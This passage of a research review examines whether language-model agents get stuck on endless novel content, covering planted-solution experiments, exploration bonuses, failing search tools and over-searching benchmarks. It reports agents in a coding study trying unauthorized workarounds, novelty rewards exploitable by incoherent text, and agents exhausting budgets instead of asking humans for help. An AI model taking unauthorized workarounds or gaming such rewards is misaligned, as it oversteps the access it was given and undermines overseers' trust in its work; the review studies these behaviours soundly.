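Even if all four premises are right, the cinema site could still capture an ordinary agent, because a fixed function can have a preference built into it. If training had left a model more likely to click again after a page of unfamiliar names, it would keep clicking until the budget ran out, with no change to its weights. Fixed weights do rule out a preference that training keeps strengthening during the run, as it did in the simulated agents.

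### Learning inside the context window

A language model can learn a good deal without changing its weights, through what is called in-context learning. After ten pages of the cinema site, it will predict the eleventh far better than it predicted the first, because the earlier pages are in its context. Some researchers interpret this as a form of Bayesian updating, in which the text so far shifts the model's probabilities towards whatever explanation fits it. On that view, the agent has a predictive model of its environment and improves it during the run.

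Amayuelas and colleagues accept much of this. They say that in-context learning can meet the first two conditions but by itself meets neither the third nor the fourth. The agent's predictions improve, but it doesn't choose its actions to improve them, and the improvement is lost when the observations drop out of the context window. They cite one attempt to meet the third condition, in which researchers trained a program to seek whatever most improved a fixed model's in-context predictions. It worked only when the program's actions left the environment unchanged.

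The fourth condition matters little for the cinema question, since a run of a few dozen clicks may fit in one context window. On longer runs, a harness that drops old pages to save space could make a repetitive site look new again. The disagreement is therefore about the third condition, for which there is little evidence. An agent may write in its reasoning that it will check the cinema's address first because that would rule out another cinema of the same name. This looks a lot like choosing an action for what it would teach. The written reasoning might not drive the choice, but the paper doesn't run the test that would help to find out. For computation hidden inside a model, the paper's own rule is to say that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying that agents don't have it.

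### Answers left in plain sight

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested how agents respond to the unexpected by leaving the solution to each task where the agent would come across it. They used three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) and AppWorld (everyday chores in simulated apps). In the first two, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command to the list the agent sees when it asks for help, with a note that the command "returns the complete solution to this task".

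Each model had ten attempts at every task. The researchers counted the runs in which the solution appeared on the agent's screen, and separately the runs in which the agent did anything with it, such as opening the file.

| Benchmark | Agent came across the solution | Agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% of runs |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
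| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The ranges cover three models. The most extreme result came from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The AppWorld note appeared in 97.5% of its runs, but the model called the command in 0.5%. Its success rate without the planted solutions was only about 40%, so using them could have raised it.

Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning in the runs where they ignored the solution, and it found no case where an agent suspected a trap. On SWE-Bench, the agents didn't mention the solution at all in their reasoning in more than 96% of these runs. At most 5% of agents on any benchmark said they preferred to solve the task themselves. The agents might still have had a trained reluctance to cheat that they didn't write about. But when the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to look for the file and run it, it did so in 95% of runs.

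The file's name made little difference. In one SWE-Bench setup, the agent used a file named SOLUTION in 8.4% of runs. When the name instead described the file as the solution to that specific task and included an instruction to read it first, the agent used it in 7.0%. Temperature also made no real difference on Terminal-Bench across the range tested. This fits the distinction between sampling and curiosity, since more random choices did not make the agent more likely to investigate what it had found.

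More reasoning did help, raising gpt-oss-120b's chance of using a solution it had found on Terminal-Bench from 18% to 46%. Telling it to explore the environment before starting raised the share of runs in which it used the solution from 23% to 29%. Telling it to be curious as well added less than one percentage point, but telling it instead to investigate every file it found raised the share to 37%. All three models date from 2025, and given the effect of reasoning, newer ones may well do better.

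These results count against the idea that agents are strongly attracted to the unexpected. A note offering the full solution is about as surprising as anything an agent will find in its working folder, and it is also useful. If surprise alone attracted agents, they would have opened the file far more often. Agents that ignore a surprising file that would solve their task seem unlikely to get stuck on worthless novelty.

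However, the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents are drawn to keep reading. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents use their environment to fetch the information they expect. An agent looking for an old cinema expects to find pages of local history, even if every name on them is new. It might keep clicking because each page fits its plan. The agents also didn't have an endless supply of files, so none had to decide when to stop opening them.

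The most successful instruction, which told the agent to investigate every file before proceeding, could even make things worse on the cinema site. A working folder contains a limited number of files, but on a site where each page links to twenty further pages, an agent that followed the instruction faithfully would never answer. A developer would still have good reason to adopt it, because it also raised the agent's success rate on the unmodified Terminal-Bench from 40.0% to 44.5%.

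### Agents with nothing to do

A task gives an agent a reason to ignore novelty, so a taste for novelty might be easier to see in an agent that has no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each with the instruction "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the harness restarted it with its full history. The agent could store and search its memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not suggest what to do.

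Most of the agents chose a subject and kept to it. In seven of the eighteen runs, they set up projects. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, began with ant colonies and proposed an algorithm in which simulated ants leave a repellent scent as well as an attractive one. It then worked out some of the mathematics, wrote code it could not run, and spent the last cycle looking for bugs. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and called the result fascinating. In the other seven runs, the agents took up philosophy and discussed identity and consciousness at length.

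The choice depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, while Grok 4 did something different each time. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and contrasts them with random exploration. An agent that develops one algorithm for ten cycles does not behave like a program that leaves each subject as soon as it becomes familiar.

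But the agents had no web access or other endless feed of new information, so anything new had to come from the model itself or from the operator's replies. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so it's hard to say how much of the exploring was spontaneous. And since the harness restarted the agent after every cycle until the tenth, the runs can't show whether an agent would have stopped on its own. Adding an endless feed of new but worthless text to the same setup, along with an equally worthless feed that repeats, would come much closer to testing for capture.

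### Bonuses for surprising answers

Researchers have added exploration bonuses to the training of language models, mostly on mathematics problems. A model that earns reward only for correct answers tends to settle early on a few ways of solving problems and stop trying others. A bonus for unusual answers is meant to delay this.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting how often the model had produced each kind of answer. They converted every answer into a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells, but most of the answers ended up in the same few cells, so the counts were useless. They turned instead to perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text. Their bonus is the average surprise per token of the model's own answer:

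B = −(1/T) · Σ log π(token)

Here T is the number of tokens and π(token) is the probability the model gave each one. B is 0.69 if every token had a probability of one half, and 2.08 if every token had a probability of one eighth. The model gets no bonus for what it reads, so a strange web page would earn it nothing directly.

The total reward is r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB), where r is the reward for the answer, B is the bonus, α scales the bonus, and ω is its weight, which falls during training. Before weighting, the scaled bonus can't exceed |r|/κ. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, ω is 1 and κ is 2. A surprising right answer then earns at most 1.5, and a surprising wrong one at most −0.5.

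The bonus is capped because nonsense is improbable too. A model that picked each word at random from 1,024 equally likely ones would have a B of 6.9 per word, the same ten bits as the surnames on the cinema site, and the surprise would not wear off while it kept doing so. This is the noisy-TV problem, except that the model produces the noise itself. Dai and colleagues warn that an unlimited bonus could reward improbable, low-quality answers. In the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that a model can exploit token-by-token novelty scores by writing incoherent text.

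The bonus raised a small model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems from 48.2 to 50.6 when it was capped and its weight dropped sharply partway through training. With the weight held constant, the average was again 48.2, so the improvement depended on the drop in weight.

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adapts random network distillation, which rewards novelty, to language models. The method's two networks take the question and the model's whole answer as input, so the novelty bonus is largest for answers unlike earlier ones. Only wrong answers receive it. Gao and colleagues add the bonus after calculating how much better or worse each answer was than expected, so that a correct answer is never penalized for resembling earlier ones. The bonus is at most 0.5 and shrinks during training.

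On puzzles that ask for an equation using four given numbers, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 47.4%. The model's answers also became longer on average, which Gao and colleagues interpret as more complex reasoning. Scoring whole answers avoids the bias towards length that they found when scoring every token, but it doesn't guarantee that the novelty is meaningful. The two networks are tiny, and their scoring doesn't require any understanding of the text, so an unfamiliar kind of nonsense could in principle score well. Yang and colleagues consider whether such scores capture meaningful novelty an open question, and note that nobody has compared the various bonuses on a shared benchmark.

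Training with either bonus could leave a model with a preference for unusual reasoning, but neither experiment tested whether that preference would extend to unusual web pages.

### Rewards for finding documents

Several recent methods for training search agents offer a reward for "information gain", but only for information about the answer. *IG-Search* (2026) bases the reward for each search on how much more probability the model gives to the correct answer after reading the retrieved documents than after reading random ones. If the probability is 0.4 with the retrieved documents and 0.1 with random ones, the reward is log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.4. Reading about the invented shopkeepers would give the model no more information about the cinema's seats than reading random documents would, so the reward would be roughly zero.

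Other versions differ mainly in how they identify useful information. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much of the correct answer appears in the search results. *StepSearch* (2025) compares the results with the documents known to be necessary and subtracts a penalty for redundancy. *SEEDS* (2026) describes a reward for opening each relevant document for the first time and a deduction for opening irrelevant ones, so every click on the cinema site would reduce the agent's reward. Despite the name, all of these rewards are closer to the value of information than to information gain.

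A reward of this kind also runs out when there is nothing more to learn about the question. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), the trained agent was tested on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. It got 11.0% right with one search, 41.4% with two and 42.6% with four. Allowing it eight searches brought no further improvement.

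Some training methods reward agents for searching more or for varying their searches. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists ReZero, which rewards each retry. The first retry earns 1, the next γ, the next γ², and so on, so the total stays below 2 when γ is 0.5. This reward doesn't depend on what the search returns, so it could encourage over-searching on a dull source as much as on a novel one. *DeepDive* (2025) combines a reward for correct answers with a smaller one for making queries different from each other, which rewards novelty in what the agent asks rather than in what it finds.

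The closest thing to a bonus for new pages comes from work on exploring web applications. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026), which used training data from 86 applications, counts a step as novel if it makes the application run code that the agent's earlier steps had not, and never counts the same state twice. By this measure, the cinema site would stop being new after a handful of clicks, however many surnames it had to draw on, because the same few lines of code produce every page. The site might therefore fail to capture an agent trained this way, even though the agent has learned to look for new behaviour with no other task in mind.

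A robot's novelty reward can cover anything the robot encounters, so designers have had to worry about distraction. *Venture* (2026) describes a novelty bonus for robots, scaled so that its average total over an attempt is a tenth of the reward for one success. Without such a limit, a robot might drop an object just because doing so is new.

Nobody seems to have published a method that rewards a search agent for opening new documents regardless of topic. The companies that make the leading agents don't disclose all the rewards they use, so one of them may have tried it. They have no obvious reason to, since even rewards for relevant documents have a mixed record. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) cites an earlier study that found only limited gains from such rewards. Many published search agents learn from an outcome reward alone, which gives no credit for novelty but can still teach an agent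 to search more.

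## Experiments with a search tool that has stopped helping

Zhang and colleagues gave seven agents a search tool that could stop working without warning while still returning text. Their experiment is the closest existing test of the choice an agent faces on the cinema site. Most of the agents could tell that the results were useless but kept searching.

### Paragraphs from the wrong question

The questions came from HotpotQA, and each needed facts from two paragraphs. For each question, the agent could search ten paragraphs, those two and eight on related subjects. It could take up to eight actions, each of which was a search, a word lookup in the current page or a submitted answer. The standard prompt included neither this limit nor the rule that a missing answer counted as wrong.

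When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph belonging to another question. An agent looking for a musician's birthplace might get a passage about a Norwegian river. Such text is new to the agent and almost never useful, much like a page from the cinema site, but it is easier to dismiss because it is off topic.

Most of the agents attempted the same 300 questions under six patterns of search tool behavior. The tool always worked in one pattern and never worked in another. In three more, it returned one, two or three useless results and then started working. In the last, it worked twice and then failed every time. The main measure is the share of correct answers, averaged over the six patterns.

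To learn whether the agents found each result useful, the researchers also copied the conversation after every search and asked the copy to rate the last result, allowing only "USEFUL" or "USELESS" as a reply. The agent never saw this exchange, so the question could not influence what it did next.

### Judging correctly and searching on

The simplest explanation for endless searching would be that agents mistake useless results for useful ones. They rarely did. The copies called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. They weren't just calling everything useless, since most models called a paragraph with the necessary facts useful 77–98% of the time when they first saw it. (Qwen2.5-7B managed only 57%.)

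The next table shows what the agents did on the dead source after five judgments of "useless" in a row. The first four are open models, listed with their sizes in billions of parameters. Search-R1 is a small model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine.

| Agent | Questions with five useless judgments in a row | Questions the agent then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
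| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 |

Qwen2.5-7B has a low total in the middle column because it often made the opposite mistake. It answered about half of the questions, typically after a single useless result.

The models would have answered more questions correctly if they had stopped searching earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 114 of the 284 questions correctly from memory alone when the harness made it answer after the fifth useless result. The three smaller open models would have been right 15–17% of the time by answering at that point, compared with at most 7% by continuing to search.

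The open models' unprompted written reasoning agreed with their copies' judgments 87–96% of the time, which is evidence against the objection that an agent may not have made these judgments until someone asked its copy. After writing five times in a row that a result was no help, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1 question out of 266 and Qwen3-8B answered 1 out of 287.

Unrelated paragraphs are easy to recognize as useless, so the researchers also tested failures that are harder to spot. In one version, the dead source returned only the question's own eight irrelevant paragraphs. In another, it returned the right pages with the necessary facts deleted. The copies now called the results useless 84–97% of the time in the first version and 76–97% in the second. After five judgments of "useless", the open models answered 2–23% of the questions in the first version and 5–21% in the second. Misjudgment probably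 matters more with sources like these, which are more like the cinema site, but the agents still usually kept searching after judging the results correctly.

*From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) does attribute the problem to distorted judgment. It describes an "inertia bias" in which models lose objectivity about their own past actions, and proposes isolating parts of the agent's context as a remedy. The resulting agent did better than the baseline on research tasks and used 33% fewer tokens. The two accounts are compatible because dismissing a paragraph about a river is easier than recognizing, forty steps into a research project, that the plan was bad.

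### Hoping for a better result

An agent could also judge every result correctly and still expect the next search to help. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked further copies of the agent how likely it was to succeed if it kept searching and how likely if it answered immediately.

Qwen3-8B was too optimistic about searching a source that had stopped helping. Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances of answering correctly straight away, while Llama-3.1-8B underestimated its own. The agents also often acted against their own estimates. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favored answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. Because these estimates are self-reports and might not reflect what drives the choice, the results weaken the over-optimism explanation but don't rule it out.

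A better defence of the agents is that the standard prompt set no penalty for searching. In the worked example of when to stop, a search with no penalty is worth running as long as it has any chance of helping. The agents also weren't told that they would run out of actions or that giving no answer would score zero. Calling their behaviour a mistake requires showing that it persists when they are told the rules.

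### Separating the evidence from the clock

Success rates can't show why an agent stopped. An agent that always answers on its sixth action might succeed as often as one that answers after five useless results, although only the second is responding to the source. If the source is useless from the start, the two behave identically.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs at the same step. In one group, the agent had judged every result so far useless. In the other, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful, so its current streak of useless results was shorter. They define Δ as the probability of answering in the first group minus the probability in the second.

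Suppose an agent that has seen five results answers in 40 of 100 runs where all five looked useless, and in 10 of 100 runs where the second result looked useful. Then Δ at that step is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. An agent that always answers on its sixth action does so in every run of both groups, so its Δ is zero. The researchers pooled the decisions made after three to six results, and left out the last action because an agent may answer then only because of the deadline.

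In simulations, agents that stopped after a set time scored zero on Δ, and one that stopped after five useless judgments in a row scored 0.38. That agent can't score 1 because it hasn't stopped in either group after three or four results. An agent that waited for seven useless judgments also scored zero. This is a weakness of the measure, because an agent that began with 95% trust in the source would be right to wait that long in the worked example, but Δ would not distinguish it from one that ignored the evidence.

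That kind of patience doesn't explain the results, however. When the researchers doubled the budget to sixteen actions without telling the agents, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 16 of 300 questions on the dead source, and Qwen3-8B only 13. Both used over fifteen searches and lookups per question.

All four open models had a slightly negative Δ under the standard prompt, from −0.02 to −0.11. A negative Δ doesn't necessarily mean the agent is irrational, since an agent that found something useful earlier has more reason to answer. In a separate analysis that allowed for this, each additional judgment of "useless" lowered the three smaller models' probability of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, when it should have raised it.

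### What telling the agents more achieved

The researchers then gave the agents the missing information, one piece at a time. The table gives the results for two of the models.

| Change | Qwen3-8B success | Qwen3-8B Δ | Qwen3-32B success | Qwen3-32B Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | −0.06 | 50.9% | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 42.3% | −0.32 | 51.7% | +0.01 |
| Permission and a stated budget | 46.4% | −0.20 | 58.1% | 0.00 |
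| Permission and a stated stopping rule | 43.9% | −0.18 | 52.6% | +0.08 |
| Permission, budget and a price per call | 45.8% | −0.19 | 57.5% | +0.09 |
| A visible count of useless results | 42.6% | −0.15 | not tested | not tested |
| Stopping rule enforced by the harness | 47.4% | +0.33 | 57.2% | +0.33 |

Allowing the models to answer from memory made almost no difference to Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B answered earlier, but at the wrong times. When the source was going to recover after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real results on 55% of questions.

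The stated budget came with a countdown and a warning that an unanswered question counted as wrong. On the dead source, Llama-3.1-8B now answered 215 of the 300 questions instead of 4, and Qwen3-8B 235 instead of 8, while Qwen2.5-7B went only from 156 to 175. All three gave most of their answers, 51–79%, on the last action. Waiting that long is sensible if searching carries no penalty, but it means that the deadline, not the source, determined when they stopped. Doubling the stated budget moved the median answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Qwen3-8B went from 5.8 searches and lookups per question to 12.0, and its success on the dead source fell from 20% to 18%.

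Waiting until the deadline to answer stops being sensible once each call carries a penalty. Zhang and colleagues also told the models about the penalty used in the worked example, 0.05 points per search or lookup. The smaller models still answered at the deadline and did no better than when told only the budget, so their problem, at least, wasn't that they didn't know the terms.

Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, answered 98.5% of the questions on the dead source when told how it would be scored. Its average success rose from 51.8% to 66.3%, above the 61.1% it reached when the harness made it stop. A small part of the gain came from better handling of badly formatted answers. It still didn't stop more readily after a longer run of useless results, so it had not learned to recognize when the source had stopped helping. But most of its earlier losses seem to have come from not knowing that guesses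 were welcome and that giving no answer earned nothing, so its single answer in 284 questions is less damning than it looks.

Explicitly telling the models to stop after five useless results in a row worked only in part. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed the rule some of the time. The other two open models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. With this prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 56.5% of the questions on the dead source.

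To test whether the agents were losing count, the researchers wrote each agent's latest judgment and running count into the conversation at every step, then asked it to weigh continuing against answering. The smaller models still didn't use the count to decide when to stop. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 19.2% to 36.0%, but only because it stopped early more or less indiscriminately.

Adding a second search tool was the most revealing change for the question of capture. The prompt described this tool as slower and more expensive, and suggested using it when the first didn't help. After the first tool stopped returning useful results, Qwen3-32B switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, usually after the first useless result. The same models almost never abandoned the first tool when the alternative was to answer, so they were persisting in searching rather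 than in using a particular source.

Qwen2.5-7B had switched tools by the fourth action on 49% of questions, and Llama-3.1-8B had on only 17%. Llama's success rate fell from 50% when the first tool worked to 5% when it didn't.

### Letting the harness decide

If agents judge results correctly but don't act on their judgments, the harness can act on those judgments instead. In this version, after the copies judged results useless five times in a row, the harness withdrew the search tools and told the agent to answer.

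Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. With the budget doubled, the median answer from Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models still came at the sixth action. The harness followed exactly the pattern that Δ measures, so the positive Δ in the table was guaranteed.

Some of the improvement came from making the agents stop. As a control, the researchers had the harness count random "useless" verdicts, issued about as often as the real ones. The random verdicts produced roughly three quarters of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B, half for Llama-3.1-8B and a fifth for Qwen3-8B. The real verdicts added the rest, between 1.1 and 2.9 percentage points.

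A simple word-matching program worked about as well overall as a language model's judgments. It marked as useless any result containing under a quarter of the question's main words. It did worse when the dead source returned on-topic paragraphs, where Llama-3.1-8B got 6% of questions right with the program and 14% with its own judgments. Such a program would probably fail on the cinema site, because the site's pages are full of cinemas, streets and dates.

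A fixed threshold also lowers success when a source recovers late. When the tool recovered after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41% to 20%, because it stopped the searches just before the useful results arrived. The researchers had chosen a threshold of five by testing different values on sources that recovered after at most three failures.

Deducting 0.05 points for each extra judgment would have made the enforced rule worse than simply stating the budget. The harness can avoid most of this penalty by using a keyword search to find judgments in the agent's written reasoning. This kept success within one percentage point of the original rule for Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen3 models, but did not work for Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom wrote down a judgment.

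The main results were repeated on 300 new questions, with predictions fixed in advance, and on a second task of checking factual claims. Stopping the search helped more on the second task, raising success by 13 to 20 percentage points, because a guess there is right half the time.

### Larger and newer models

Claude Sonnet 5 was the main exception. It attempted only 100 questions, but it answered 69 of them on the dead source without any special prompt. When to stop searching also depended partly on the evidence. The researchers hadn't saved all its judgments, so they compared a source that failed from the start with one that failed from the third result. At the same step, Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the source had never worked. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was −2 points.

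Even Sonnet 5 didn't do this reliably. The enforced rule took effect on 65 of the 100 questions, and without it the agent had used up its whole budget on 29 of those. Enforcing the rule raised the agent's success rate on the dead source from 40% to 51%. The gain across all six patterns was 2.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance with so few questions.

Reasoning at length made agents stop sooner but not better at judging when to stop. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the questions when the source was dead, up from 11% with the mode off. But when the source would recover after two failures, it answered 47% of the questions before seeing any real result, up from 2%. It still did better on average, because its guesses from memory were often right.

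Search-R1's training rewarded it for correct answers, so it might have learned when searching stops helping. But on the dead source it usually stopped either very early or not at all, answering after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searching until the budget ran out on 45%. It was no more likely to stop after a long run of failed searches than after a short one. Its judgments of search results are hard to interpret, because copies of it also called 89% of genuine results useless.

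The researchers used more advanced models, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol, only to label text, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models of that class. The nearest thing to a follow-up is a study of coding agents. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took solvable programming tasks and broke something in the environment, for instance by making the source code read-only. They defined in advance what an agent would have to see to know that only outside help could fix the problem. On average, agents had seen this evidence after about seven or eight of the eighty steps allowed.

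Across eight models, in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent gathered enough evidence to know it, but in 33.5% it still used up the budget. In some runs, the agents tried unauthorized workarounds. This is weaker evidence of a gap between judgment and action than the search experiment provides, because the researchers decided when the evidence was sufficient, and an agent that continued past that point may not have concluded that it needed help.

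Adding a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that exhausted the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. It helped Claude Haiku 4.5 a lot but hardly affected Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had also improved sharply in the search experiment when the prompt allowed guessing. For some models, part of the problem may be that they don't treat stopping short of the goal as allowed.

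### Knowing and doing in simpler tasks

Researchers call this kind of failure a knowing–doing gap, and have found it in decisions much simpler than when to abandon a source.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models call a tool only when they need it. A tool counted as unnecessary for a question if the model answered correctly without it in all ten attempts. By this standard, four small models either called a tool needlessly or failed to call one they needed on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator needlessly on 38% of the arithmetic problems, and Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it when necessary on 39%.

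They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, one to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it was about to call it. Most mistakes occurred when the first classifier was right but the model's action didn't match its prediction. Using the first classifier to force or block calls cut Qwen3-8B's error rate on arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4%.

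So the activations contain information that the model isn't using properly. It is less clear whether they represent the need for the tool itself, because a classifier could succeed on arithmetic just by detecting long sums. The classifier did less well on factual questions, where difficulty is harder to see from the wording. Cheng and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as correlational.

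They also tried asking the model whether it needed a tool before letting it proceed. Qwen3-8B then contradicted its stated judgment on only 2% of arithmetic problems. But the judgments themselves were poor, and asking for them changed what the model did on 49% of the problems. A single yes or no seems easy to stick to. In the search experiment, a written count of useless results did not bring the agent's actions into line with its judgments, perhaps because it had to turn a series of judgments into a decision to give up.

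Newer models show the gap too, though not consistently. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) scores models separately on knowing and acting. On one set of single-step tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 99% for knowing and 58% for acting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning scored 94% and 4%. On a set of multi-step tasks, GPT-4o scored 5% for knowing and 65% for acting, so a model can act well without doing well on this kind of test of knowing.

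The gap can also produce too little exploration. In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) had the model Gemma2 27B choose repeatedly between buttons with different unknown payoffs. They asked it to use a standard method that adds a bonus to each button's average payoff, with larger bonuses for buttons it has tried less often. The model did the calculation correctly 87% of the time. But even then, about 60% of the time it chose the best button it had already tried, and only about 20% of the time did it choose the button its calculation favored.

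If language models were strongly attracted to novelty, it should have been easy to see here. The model had just worked out that an untried button was the better choice, and it still preferred a familiar one. Given ten buttons and fifty turns, it never pressed about a third of the buttons.

Gemma2 2B, a much smaller model in the same family, instead tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if the payoff was low. In such a model, seven searches in a row would make an eighth more likely, whatever they had returned. This could explain some of the persistence of small search agents, although nobody has tested it on the dead source, and the larger model mostly lacked this tendency. Reinforcement learning also reduced it. When training included an added reward for untried buttons, the 2B model explored 70% of the buttons instead of 50%, so training can make a language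 model more likely to try new actions.

### No duller source for comparison

The search experiment never varied novelty. Once the tool stopped helping, it returned text from other questions in the main version, and on-topic paragraphs or pages with the necessary facts deleted in the harder ones. The researchers never compared any of these with an equally useless source that differed only in repeating itself. The agents' persistence therefore can't count as capture, because they might have searched just as long if the tool had returned the same passage every time.

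Other results make that plausible. The broken coding environments mostly returned repeated refusals rather than new text, yet a third of the runs that needed outside help continued until the budget ran out. Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, tested deepseek-flash on a simulated door whose key was already listed in front of the model. Yin stated in the prompt that an optional inspection would only repeat this information, but the model still inspected the key in 14 of 48 sessions. In three of those, it had already named the right key.

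Small changes to the prompt also mattered more than the value of the check. When an exchange about penguins came before the task, the agent made no inspections. In a related test, putting the inspection tool first in the menu raised the number of sessions with a needless check from 1 in 12 to 9 in 12. Neither change gave the agent anything new to find. An experiment comparing a novel source with a dull one would therefore have to keep such details identical, because their effect could easily be larger than that of novelty.

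Novelty could still matter by making unhelpful results harder to recognize. When a working search returned one of the irrelevant but on-topic paragraphs, Qwen3-8B called it useful 36% of the time when it first appeared and 8% of the time when it reappeared, though it was equally unhelpful both times.

This would make the enforced rule slower to stop an agent on a source of fresh, on-topic pages than on one that repeated itself, because any "useful" verdict resets the count. If each judgment were independent and these rates held throughout, the rule would take about 23 results on average to stop the agent on the fresh source, and between six and seven on the repetitive one. The difference would probably be smaller in practice, since Qwen3-8B called on-topic paragraphs useless 86.5% of the time when the source returned nothing else. But a harness that relied on the agent's judgments could itself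 cause capture, which the experiment was not designed to detect.

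## Needless searching and early stopping in benchmarks and their logs

Even when the search tool works properly, agents often keep searching on ordinary benchmark questions after they stop finding useful results, though they seldom repeat the same query. Some agents instead stop too soon, and for at least one widely used model this was far more common than getting lost.

### Questions that searching cannot answer

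The cinema question has no answer online, so the right response is to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests how a search tool affects the way models handle such questions. Its benchmark, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some ask about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or leave out necessary context, such as which Georgia the user means when asking for its capital. The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and subject, so that models couldn't tell them apart by superficial features.

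Nine models attempted each question without search and with up to ten searches. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, a relative gain of 24.0%. On the unanswerable ones, correct abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, a relative loss of 12.8%.

Much of that loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 percentage points on average, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. A model can also fail to abstain without failing to stop searching, for example by searching once and confidently giving a wrong answer.

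To measure needless searching more directly, Xie and colleagues took correct runs from six of the models, removed the last searches one at a time, and asked for an answer from what was left. The models had made 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is 70.5% more than necessary, but only about one needless search for every four questions.

### What a correct answer costs

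Xie and colleagues' main measure is tokens per correctness:

TPC = Σ(g + 0.25x + 500s) / number of correct responses

For each question, g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads, and s is the number of searches. The weights roughly follow market prices, at which a search costs about as much as writing 500 tokens. Correct abstentions count as correct responses, while wrong answers add only to the cost.

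Suppose a model writes 200 tokens per question, reads 2,000 and searches once. Its total is 200 + 500 + 500 = 1,200, and if it gets 60% of questions right, its TPC is 2,000. If a second search adds another 2,000 tokens of reading and raises accuracy to 61%, the TPC rises to about 3,600.

The researchers then varied the maximum number of searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Overall accuracy here is the average of its scores on answerable and unanswerable questions.

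| Search limit | Overall accuracy | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120 |

Accuracy on the answerable questions peaked at a limit of about seven. Correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3% over the whole range, so overall accuracy stopped rising earlier, at a limit of three.

A rising TPC doesn't prove that searches are wasted. The first search brought the biggest accuracy gain in the table, yet it also raised TPC nearly fivefold. Whether that search was worthwhile depends on the value of a correct answer, and Xie and colleagues accept that a medical diagnosis justifies more searching than casual conversation does. TPC also nearly doubled between limits of three and nineteen without any gain in accuracy, which is stronger evidence of over-searching. The trend is more informative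 than the absolute figures, since o4-mini's TPC was only about 1,020 in the main comparison, where the limit was ten.

Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled its TPC, from 517 to 1,492, but hardly changed its accuracy. Xie and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning may encourage over-searching. But TPC also counts reasoning tokens, so the model may have reasoned longer without searching more.

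### Noisy sources and missing evidence

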